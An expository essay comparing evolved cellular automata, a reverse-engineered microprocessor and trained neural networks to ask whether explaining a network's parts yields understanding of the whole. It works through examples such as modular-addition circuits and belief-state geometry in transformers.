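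A rule table can contain information that nobody has looked for, so the inventors' aims do not settle what can be read from it. The original wording of the rule includes a majority vote, but that does not show that the rule classifies well, since the plain local majority rule is only a majority vote and scores zero. Two readable sentences about neighbouring cells were enough to derive the particles, but researchers had to run the rule to find out how well it classifies.

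### Chaining neighbouring cells together

Prime implicants describe what one cell needs to know. Pita's method combines them across neighbouring cells, so that larger patterns might follow from the table. It works like this for radius-1 rules:

1. Two neighbouring cells look at four cells in total, and both of them look at the middle two, which are the updating cells themselves. Choose a prime implicant for each updating cell. If the two require different values in a shared cell, discard the pair. Otherwise the pair is a tile.
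2. Check whether both prime implicants require a value in the same shared cell. If they do, the tile is coupled. If they don't, it is decoupled, as when 0#0 follows 0#0 and each requires only the shared cell that the other ignores.
3. Chain the tiles together with a transducer, a machine with a finite number of internal states. It reads one prime implicant at a time from left to right and remembers which values the next one must respect. A loop in this machine is a chain of tiles that can repeat for ever. Pita looks for loops that leave some cells free, because neither neighbouring prime implicant requires a value there.
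4. Go through all 16 possible windows of four cells. For each of the two middle cells, use the applicable prime implicants with the most wildcards. If no choice produces a coupled tile, coupling is impossible in that window.
5. Check whether decoupling lasts, by taking every string of six cells whose three overlapping windows are all decoupled and testing whether the middle window is still decoupled after one step.

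Pita compares rules 18 and 30, whose space-time diagrams both look random:

| | Rule 18 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime implicants that give 0 | 0#0, 1#1, #1# | 000, 1#1, 11# |
| Prime implicants that give 1 | 001, 100 | 100, 0#1, 01# |
| Windows where coupling is impossible | 5 | 0 |
| Windows where coupling depends on the choice | 0 | 4 |
| Loop that leaves cells free | yes | no |
| Decoupled neighbours in a run | 26.1% | 0% |

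All six prime implicants of rule 30 specify the left neighbour, because flipping that neighbour always flips the output. Under rule 18, by contrast, a cell that is 1 becomes 0 whatever its neighbours are, and a cell between two 0s becomes 0 whatever its own state is. Pita proposes that a rule forms self-sustaining domains only if it has a loop that leaves cells free, at least one window where coupling is impossible, and decoupling that passes the one-step check. Rule 18 meets all three conditions and rule 30 meets none.

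The tables do differ, but the link to rule 18's domain is looser than it first appears. The loop's tiles are all coupled and alternate between 1#1 and #1#, which describes a row where every second cell is 1. Rule 18 turns every cell in such a row to 0 in one step. Pita recovers the domain by replacing each required 1 with the output of its prime implicant, which is 0, and leaving the other cells free. This gives the right pattern, but the pattern also follows directly from 0#0.

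The five windows are 0000, 0110, 0111, 1110 and 1111. Only 0000 can occur inside the domain, since the others contain adjacent 1s, which make a particle. If the domain's free cells are random, a quarter of its windows are 0000, which fits the 26.1 per cent Pita measured. Most neighbouring cells inside the domain are therefore coupled. The persistence check also reveals little about the free cells, because all five strings it tests on rule 18 end up with 0000 in the middle.

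### The test on all elementary rules

Pita also tested the method on all 256 elementary rules, which fall into 88 classes when mirror images and colour-swapped versions are grouped together. For each class, Pita ran 50 random starts on a ring of 101 cells for 200 steps, ignored the first 50 steps, and measured the share of neighbouring cells that were decoupled. The number of windows where coupling is impossible predicted this share with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings of the classes were identical. Other quantities calculated from the rule tables, such as the number of prime implicants, reached at most 0.71.

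Part of this correlation is built in. The measured share is the total frequency of the decoupled windows:

θ = Σ μ(*w*), summed over the windows *w* where coupling is impossible,

where μ(*w*) is how often the window *w* occurs in the run. A rule with no such windows must have a share of zero, and a rule with all 16 must have a share of one. That settles 31 of the 88 classes by definition. If all windows were equally frequent, the share would be exactly the number of decoupled windows divided by 16. For the other 57 classes, the test shows that runs usually don't avoid the decoupled windows, which nobody could have taken for granted.

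Rules 8, 128, 136 and 164 each have at least two windows where coupling is impossible, but none of these windows appeared in the measured part of the runs. Rules 57 and 156 have only one such window each, but it appeared so often in their runs that more than 30 per cent of neighbours were decoupled.

The method predicts where neighbouring cells update without a shared requirement, but it does not describe a computation. Pita's classification mixes rules from Wolfram's classes 2, 3 and 4. Rule 110 has no windows where coupling is impossible, although it has a regular background with moving structures that can carry out any computation. That background is a domain by the usual definition, so rule 110 is a counterexample to Pita's proposed conditions unless "domain" means only a decoupled region.

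The transducer also fails to detect that Rule 54's background repeats every two steps, because it reads one row at a time. Pita suggests combining transducers over several steps, but this makes the number of states grow exponentially.

For a single row, the number of possible states grows as 3²ʳ, where *r* is the radius. That is 9 states at radius 1, 81 at radius 2 and 729 at radius 3, the radius of the density rules. A computer can easily handle 729 states, but from radius 2 onwards, three neighbourhoods can overlap in ways that tiles made of two prime implicants may not capture, which is a harder problem. Pita leaves larger radii to future work, so the method does not yet apply to the evolved density rules.

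### What a rule permits and what its runs produce

Pita distinguishes what a rule permits from what occurs when the rule is run. In the formula above, the rule table alone determines which windows count as decoupled, but the runs determine how often each one occurs. The same distinction applies to domains and particles.

The mirror-image version of the hand-written density rule, for example, permits stripes with the repeating pattern 001. Every 0 has another 0 three places to its right, and every 1 has another 1 three places to its left, so no cell changes. The stripes satisfy the formal definition of a domain, but the rule's catalogue doesn't include them. If a white region lies to their left, the leftmost 1 has 0s in the first and third places to its left and turns to 0. The next 1 does the same a step later, so the white region advances through the stripes at three cells per step.

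Mendonça and Simões found a similar case in a four-state automaton from the 1978 paper. Its inventors expected runs to end with every cell in one of two states. But a single entry in the table shows that a row also stays unchanged if every cell is in a particular third state. In simulations on fairly small rings, with all four states equally likely at the start, about 1 per cent of runs ended there. This outcome became very rare on larger rings, so Mendonça and Simões attribute it to small ring size.

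The evolved density rules from generations 13 and 17 both permit block-growing borders, but these borders are common in runs of the generation 13 rule and rare in runs of the generation 17 rule.

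## The argument from automata to trained networks, premise by premise

The developers of a trained network can read every weight and record every activation, so their access is as complete as the Santa Fe group's access to its automata. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "nothing about the learning process is hidden" and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, writes in *On optimism for interpretability* that whatever happens in a model is "fully observable if we just knew how to look".

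An evolved automaton is fully observable too, and people still had to work out how it does its task. This suggests an argument about trained networks:

1. Someone can know an automaton's rule completely without knowing the algorithm it carries out.
2. Trained networks resemble evolved automata in the respects that matter. Their basic operations are simple and known, a search selected them for performance alone, and each computation involves many parts.
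3. Some claims to understand a network rest on explaining its parts one at a time.
4. Those claims therefore do not establish that anyone understands the whole network.

The argument concludes only that explanations of every part of a network are not enough evidence that someone understands the whole. Each explanation may still be true, and someone may come to understand the whole network in another way. The density automaton refutes the general principle that whoever understands every part understands the whole, but the principle can still be reliable in most cases. For example, someone who knows what every line of a shopping bill is for understands the bill. The argument therefore depends mostly on how well the comparison with automata shows that networks are likely to be among the exceptions.

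### Knowing the rule and knowing the algorithm

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) uses the three levels that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed for studying the brain. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the process it uses to solve the problem, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the process. With the 32-digit density rule, researchers knew the problem and the machinery from the start, but not the algorithm, which compares neighbouring blocks by how long particles take to cross them.

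The premise is compatible with people working out the algorithm from the rule. For example, they can derive the main particles of the hand-written 1978 rule from its table. But the derivation is extra work that someone who had only memorised the table would not have done.

Even a short description can fail to show people how a system works. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes shortening an explanation's description as a measurable way to improve it. The density rule's table takes up only 128 bits, about as much as sixteen typed characters, and it predicts every cell exactly. The particle catalogue is longer and less accurate, but people learn how the automaton works from it. The paper acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity and so model human readers poorly.

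### A microprocessor with every transistor known

Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains could explain a machine that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. A simulation based on that reconstruction is accurate enough to run classic video games, and it shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

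Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the chip. They simulated ten seconds of each and analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain. A good answer would have resembled the account engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that adds them. This account largely ignores individual transistors.

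In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 were each necessary for exactly one game. Each transistor helps with some simple function, such as addition, and none is specific to a game, but someone who knew nothing about processors might conclude from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

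The other analyses had similar problems:

| What they did | What they found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | All the transistors are physically alike |
| Compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors seem strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
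| Averaged the switching within regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Tested whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences and some false ones | The accumulator affects the registers, which the test missed in Pitfall |
| Summarised all the transistors' activity with six signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both patterns are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

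The simulations were limited to the start of each game, with nobody playing, and Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive. They blame the methods for the failure, since anyone who has studied the processor's design can understand it. They suggest that experiments isolating a single computation would have helped, as would a theory that gave them a reason to look for adders.

This analysis failed even though its six signals summarise the whole chip. The signals capture real large-scale patterns, but they do not show how the chip adds two numbers. Looking at a whole system therefore does not guarantee understanding it. Engineers also designed the chip in layers, so a readable account of it was certain to exist, whereas a trained network may not have one.

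### How far trained networks resemble evolved automata

A typical neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, much as the genetic algorithm kept the tables with the best scores. Ordinary training does not reward a readable method. Despite these similarities, there are four large differences.

The first difference is that a network's parts can specialise. All cells in an automaton follow the same table, so no cell can have its own role, whereas each neuron in a network has its own weights. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, reports that the field assumes internal components take on specific roles during training. If they do, studying one neuron can reveal something about how the network works that studying one cell cannot reveal about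 an automaton, which weakens the argument.

Specialisation among neurons weakens the argument from automata less if their roles are not clear-cut, and many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. A neuron may also be better compared to a single entry in the rule table, which is specialised because it acts in only one situation. Even so, the two entries behind the checkerboard mattered for performance in some density rules and not in others, so a part can have a definite role that still depends on all the other parts.

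Networks also have long-range connections. In the density automaton, information can only pass from neighbour to neighbour, so the rule needs moving particles to carry it. Most large language models are transformers, which use an attention mechanism that lets each position in a text draw on any earlier position within a single layer. Transformers do not need relays, so there is less reason to expect anything like particles in them. Direct connections can also make a computation easy to read, as in the two-layer network that classifies density by connecting all 149 cells to one neuron.

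But local connections also helped the Santa Fe group see the automaton's large patterns. Because cells influence only their neighbours, these patterns show up as patches and lines in a space-time diagram. The neurons in a layer usually have no natural order, so researchers have no comparable picture to search for patterns. Attention therefore makes a hidden global algorithm less likely, but it also makes any that exists harder to find.

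Automata and networks also differ in their number of steps. An automaton applies one rule repeatedly, up to 298 times in the density task. A network produces each output by passing activations through a fixed number of layers, each usually with its own weights. Undecidability results about a system's entire future do not apply to a single pass through these layers, which researchers can follow from the first layer to the last.

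However, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token is added to the input for the next. A long answer can therefore use the same weights thousands of times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour unfolding over many tokens is still hard to analyse. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists long interactions and the use of software tools among the reasons near-complete reverse-engineering seems far out of reach. The fixed number of layers therefore helps much less in explaining a long task than in explaining a single token.

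*The limited upside of interpretability* extends the comparison with automata by arguing that an advanced AI system interacting with its environment will plausibly be computationally irreducible, so the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it. This is a conjecture, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found that even a universal automaton can follow a simple law at large scales. The post also allows that coarse-grained models have a realistic chance of making robust predictions.

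The remaining difference is how much the parts already contain. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. (Melanie Mitchell also helped to evolve the density rules.) In "knowledge-out" systems, such as gases, simple elements produce complex behaviour by interacting in simple ways. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from the environment, and learning or evolution adapts each component individually.

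Evolved density rules are somewhere in between, because their cells are identical but selection shaped their rule table. That table can store at most 128 bits of what the search discovered. One terabyte of weights could hold more than sixty billion such tables, so a network's parts may directly encode much more of its method. This weakens the argument, because reading the parts could then reveal more than reading a rule table does.

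Krakauer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model matches every detail of its environment and needs no coarse-grained internal model. Such a network would have no hidden global algorithm, so the right method would be to explain its special cases one by one, although the list might be far too long for anyone to read.

Krakauer and colleagues do not claim that real language models have reached this extreme, and they argue that a model's outward behaviour cannot settle the question. They are criticising loose claims about emergence. They would use the term only where researchers have identified coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations, so a sudden jump in a test score is not enough. The evidence they ask for would have to come from studying the insides of networks. The density rule's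 particles would largely meet this standard.

In an exchange about language models and linguistics, Nefdt and Ladyman used the Game of Life to show how complex patterns can arise from simple rules. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that the Game of Life is simple at the lowest level, whereas beliefs and desires are real patterns that are notoriously complex at that level. Trained networks combine simple operations with complicated weights, so automata are a good model only for the operations.

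These differences make it less likely that a network's algorithm is as well hidden as the density rule's, but it still isn't safe to assume that understanding a network's parts is enough to understand the network.

### Who claims to understand networks part by part

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton called a model decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. A medical decision tree qualifies if every branch is a plain test, such as whether the patient's blood pressure is above a certain value.

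Taken literally, this definition also covers the density automaton. Each input is the state of one cell, each bit of the table gives the response to one pattern, and each calculation is a look-up. But Lipton distinguished decomposability from understanding the whole model. He used the term simulatability for a model that a person can take in at once and work through in a reasonable time. The automaton fails that test because a single run can take tens of thousands of look-ups.

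The early research on circuits also studied interactions between parts. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. The first post set out to explain how neurons work "in terms of their weights", which connect neurons to one another. Barez and colleagues say the programme treated networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms.

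Kowalska and Kwaśnicka come closer to the third premise. They write that the field starts from the premise that neurons can be understood, "and therefore the connections between them", and that it builds upward from small components toward a comprehensive understanding. The density automaton shows that this inference needs its own argument, because every entry in the rule table and every connection is known, but what they do together is not obvious. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka acknowledge that current work covers only fragments of that goal and falls short of a holistic understanding.

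Other recent statements of aims are similarly cautious about what researchers have achieved. Gao (2025), in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, wants to understand neural networks fully, but reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures of success researchers can think of. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) claims full understanding "even at the lowest levels of abstraction", but only of particular circuits in specially trained models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* adds that this work is far from explaining the complex behaviours of the company's most powerful models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems where a partial understanding is useful.

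None of these works claims that anyone has understood a large network by explaining its parts one at a time, so the third premise has few clear examples among published claims. It better describes a hope behind some research, or a conclusion that readers might draw from a long list of explained parts.

How strong the argument is also depends on what kind of part researchers have explained. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is highly active at the word "blue" and nearly silent elsewhere. If changing its activation also shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts, we can say that the neuron stands for blue. The argument applies directly to explanations like this, because they establish what the neuron responds to and one of its effects, but not what the rest of the network does with its signal.

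Cataloguing features goes further, because a feature can be a pattern across many neurons. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's activations into thousands of features. But a list of features resembles a list of the density rule's domains and particles without the particles' speeds or collision results. That second list shows that white, black and checkerboard regions occur, but it isn't enough to predict which colour will take over. So the argument also applies to anyone who measures how much of a network they understand by the share of its features that have labels.

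Tracing a circuit means following how features or other parts affect one another to produce a behaviour, which is more like working out the collision results. Defenders of circuit research can therefore fairly object that the argument is aimed at something they do not do. But the same problem can also arise with circuits. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers may find a real causal pathway without finding all the others that contribute, which makes it hard to tell whether the pathway they found would be sufficient.

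When the density rule ran on the ring with five small black islands, every collision followed the catalogue, but the rule still gave the wrong answer because of how the blocks were arranged. Similarly, we could explain each circuit in a network separately and still not know what happens when several are active at once.

### The complex-systems critics and the replies

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go much further than the four-step argument. They recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will not succeed.

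Hendrycks and Hiscott start from the idea that AI models are complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, predict the weather without following every molecule in the air. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that terabytes of weights could be reduced to an explanation of about a paragraph, because a model that could be explained so briefly could probably be much smaller. A summary short enough to grasp would also leave out rare cases, where the risks often are. They then review a decade of methods that raised hopes and disappointed, and call the returns "roughly nonexistent".

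Their alternative is representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the main units of analysis and uses them to change a model's behaviour. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

The history of the density rule partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. The Santa Fe group found the domains by looking at large patterns, not by studying table entries. The particle account also leaves out the kinds of cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott, such as very close competitions and errors made before condensation.

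Their point about compression is weaker. On a ring with only two blocks, comparing the blocks' lengths predicts the winner. This explanation is short because it answers one question about one kind of configuration, so it does not show that a much smaller automaton could do the whole task. The top-down approach also has risks. The six signals from the microprocessor were large-scale patterns too, and the Santa Fe group had to change entries in the table to test whether the checkerboard mattered.

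Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply to the charge that the field is reductionist. In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon, and one mechanism can be nested inside another. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in a larger mechanism, then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both levels are equally mechanistic.

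By this definition, the particle account is a mechanistic explanation. The particles are the entities, and moving and colliding are their activities. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "mechanistic", which Hendrycks and Hiscott associate with neurons and circuits.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They think the best way to divide it depends on what researchers want to explain, predict or change. The same is true of the density rule. The particle catalogue is better for predicting which block will win, but counting the 1s in the table can reveal a possible bias between colours that the catalogue does not show.

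This answers the complaint that mechanistic research must start from the smallest parts, but not the complaint about results, because researchers still have to find the right larger parts. Google DeepMind partly agrees with the critics about results. Its team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, although it still considers them valuable for discovering unexpected things. The team also reports partial progress and useful applications to safety, which is a more favourable assessment than "roughly nonexistent".

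Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that a divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI fails to show how trained systems work as a whole. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar complaint, but Kästner and Crook draw the opposite conclusion, that researchers should pursue mechanistic interpretability to fix the problem. Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts coarse statistics of training, as physics might, and expect mechanistic interpretability to complement it as the biology of deep learning.

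### The automata did become intelligible

Optimists can point out that researchers eventually understood the evolved density rules, even though nobody had designed them. Gao hopes for similar progress with networks, starting with small ones. If researchers fully understood a model like GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, they could use what they learned to make its successor easier to understand.

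The density rule was an unusually favourable case, though. The group knew exactly what task it performed, could see its three domains without a filter, and could test an idea on thousands of runs. Other automata have been harder to analyse. Pita knew of no regular domain in rule 30, for example, even though its table is much shorter. Success with density classification shows that an evolved system can have a readable high-level description, but not that every evolved system does.

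A reader commenting on Gao's post raises another difficulty, that AI models inherit more of the world's detail than any human can hold in mind. Gao could reply that a person only needs to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But the commenter argues that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. Less certain answers are also hard to get, partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for a part that researchers have disabled.

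Automata are much easier in this respect because their connections are local. At radius 3, a cell's state after ten steps depends on at most 61 cells of the starting configuration. A transformer has no such limit within its input, because attention allows any earlier token to affect the next one.

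## Parts and global structure found inside trained networks

Researchers have worked out how some trained networks carry out a task. In some cases they began with single neurons or features and built up to an algorithm. In others they needed a large-scale description before they could explain what the parts did.

### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero once they reach a fixed value *P*. A clock does this with *P* = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add with *P* = 113 and worked out the method the transformers had learned. Each network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

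The main network has one layer with 512 neurons and only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Anyone can run it on all of them and record what every neuron does, so we can know these parts about as completely as we know the entries in a rule table.

In the recordings, a neuron's activation rises and falls in a wave of steady frequency as one input runs from 0 to 112. The first neuron completes 42 cycles over that range. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variation. These formulas describe the individual neurons well, but they do not explain how the network adds.

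The explanation comes from treating numbers as angles. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113, and place the number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*. The network first turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of that point, and does the same for *b*. It then combines them using the standard identities for adding angles:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

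sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The last step compares the combined angle with each candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. The numbers wrap round automatically, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 is at 90 degrees (cosine 0, sine 1). For 10 + 3, the first two identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The last step gives 1 o'clock a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 a score of 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, a score of −1.

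With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. For example, 100 + 30 is 130, which wraps round to 17. At frequency 14, the answer 17 scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998, because it is eight places further on and 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn of 113. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only about 1.4.

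Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network and measuring its loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | Rises by 3 per cent |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons that carry the sines and cosines | Falls by 50 per cent |
| Remove those ten combinations | Rises to 5.27, worse than scoring all answers equally |
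| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | Falls by 70 per cent |

The second and fourth changes improved the network, so what the account leaves out slightly hurt its performance. These results are stronger than those from the particle models of the density rule, partly because the researchers could change the network itself and rerun it on every input.

The first clue came from the network's parts, in which one member of the team noticed unexpected periodic patterns. These suggested using a Fourier transform, which rewrites any pattern as a sum of waves. The table that turns input numbers into activations looks complicated, but after the transform almost all of it lies at six frequencies, and the rest of the network uses five of them.

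The algorithm is spread across many neurons. For example, 44 neurons share frequency 14, and suitably weighted sums of neuron activations give the cosine and sine of the combined angle. Still, each neuron's frequency is an ingredient of the algorithm, so studying single neurons helped the researchers much more than studying single bits would help explain the density rule.

The Fourier description also showed that the network was forming a general method while its accuracy on new pairs was still poor. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It memorised those early on but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement is called grokking. When the researchers measured the loss using only the five key frequencies, it began to fall thousands of passes before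 the ordinary loss on new pairs did.

### One algorithm or two

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and reported that similar networks can learn a different one. They trained transformers to add with *P* = 59. In one version, they fixed the attention so that it always treats the two inputs equally. This network also places numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint falls inside the circle, in a slice that indicates the answer, so they called this method the pizza. The two methods give each answer these scores:

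- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes the pizza method unreliable when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 11 and 5, so the method can't use the midpoint to tell the correct answers, 2 and 4, apart. An odd *P* has no exact opposites, but the method is still unreliable for nearly opposite pairs.

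Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. This network got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, and 91.4 per cent with three. The pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the one-circle scores, while the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

Later work disputes that these are separate algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had trained, and studied all the neurons of one frequency together. Before its cut-off at zero, each first-layer neuron roughly adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. If both waves have the same shift, φ, the sum is

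cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) = (cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos φ − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin φ

The two brackets are the same for every neuron in the group, and together they give twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Dozens of neurons therefore carry only two independent numbers. Both downloaded networks formed the disc that the pizza method predicts, and in each, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the group. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two designs had nearly identical distributions of shifts.

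This is good evidence that the first layers do the same thing, but the networks' outputs still differ. Zhong's team measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. The pizza network got 0.17 and the clock network got 0.85. Whether the networks use two different algorithms depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm.

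*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general description that covers both. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in all the sets. In the example above, frequency 14 narrows the answer down to 17 and other numbers at steps of eight from it, such as 9 and 25, and the remaining frequencies eliminate all of these except 17. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

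The general description predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of *P*, which could not be inferred from any single neuron. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this prediction over a wide range of values. The description leaves out how a particular network combines its two inputs, much as the particle catalogue shared by two density rules leaves out the differences between their rule tables.

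*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same mathematics in a different kind of network, an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. It also uses periodic features and trigonometric identities. The researchers could look for periodic features from the start because they knew from earlier work what to expect.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

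Another group predicted a large-scale pattern before looking inside a network. They used computational mechanics, the framework Crutchfield's group had used to define domains in cellular automata, and trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between internal states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to work out which state the model is probably in.

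*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, giving sequences such as 010 011 011 010. The process has three hidden states, which determine whether the next token is 0, 1 or random. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each state a probability of one third.

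Suppose the first token is a 1. The process may have been in the state that always emits 1, which contributes a probability of 1/3, or in the random state, which emits 1 half the time and contributes 1/6. Dividing both by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3. In the first case the random bit comes next, and in the second the cycle starts again with 0. Further tokens change the probabilities in the same way:

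| Tokens seen | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three middle columns are the observer's belief state. In general, if η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then seeing token *x* changes it to

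η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where *T*⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of emitting *x* during each possible move between states, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of seeing *x*, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Three rows of the table give the same chances for the next token but different chances for later ones. After 1 0 1, the token after next is certain to be 0, whereas after 1 0 it is 1 three times out of four. An observer who remembered only the next-token chances would lose information needed to predict the token after next.

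In computational mechanics, a causal state is the set of all pasts that lead to the same predictions about the whole future, and a process's ε-machine is the machine that moves between its causal states. In the example, an observer eventually becomes certain of the position in the cycle, and the three possible beliefs at that point correspond to the causal states. Rule 18's domain has a similar pattern along a row of cells, except that every second cell is free instead of every third token. The domain filter also had to read a few cells before it could identify the pattern.

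With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, in which smaller copies of the pattern appear inside larger ones. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences, then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at each position to the three probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. The map's outputs closely matched the fractal.

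A flexible enough fit might produce a fractal from almost any data, so they ran controls. Fitting the map on 20 per cent of the data still gave the correct fractal on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point at the centre of the triangle. The original fractal also became clearer during training, as the network's predictions improved.

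A second process shows that such a pattern can be spread across layers. The process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about it. The researchers couldn't recover these beliefs well from any single layer, but they could from the activations of all the layers together. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31).

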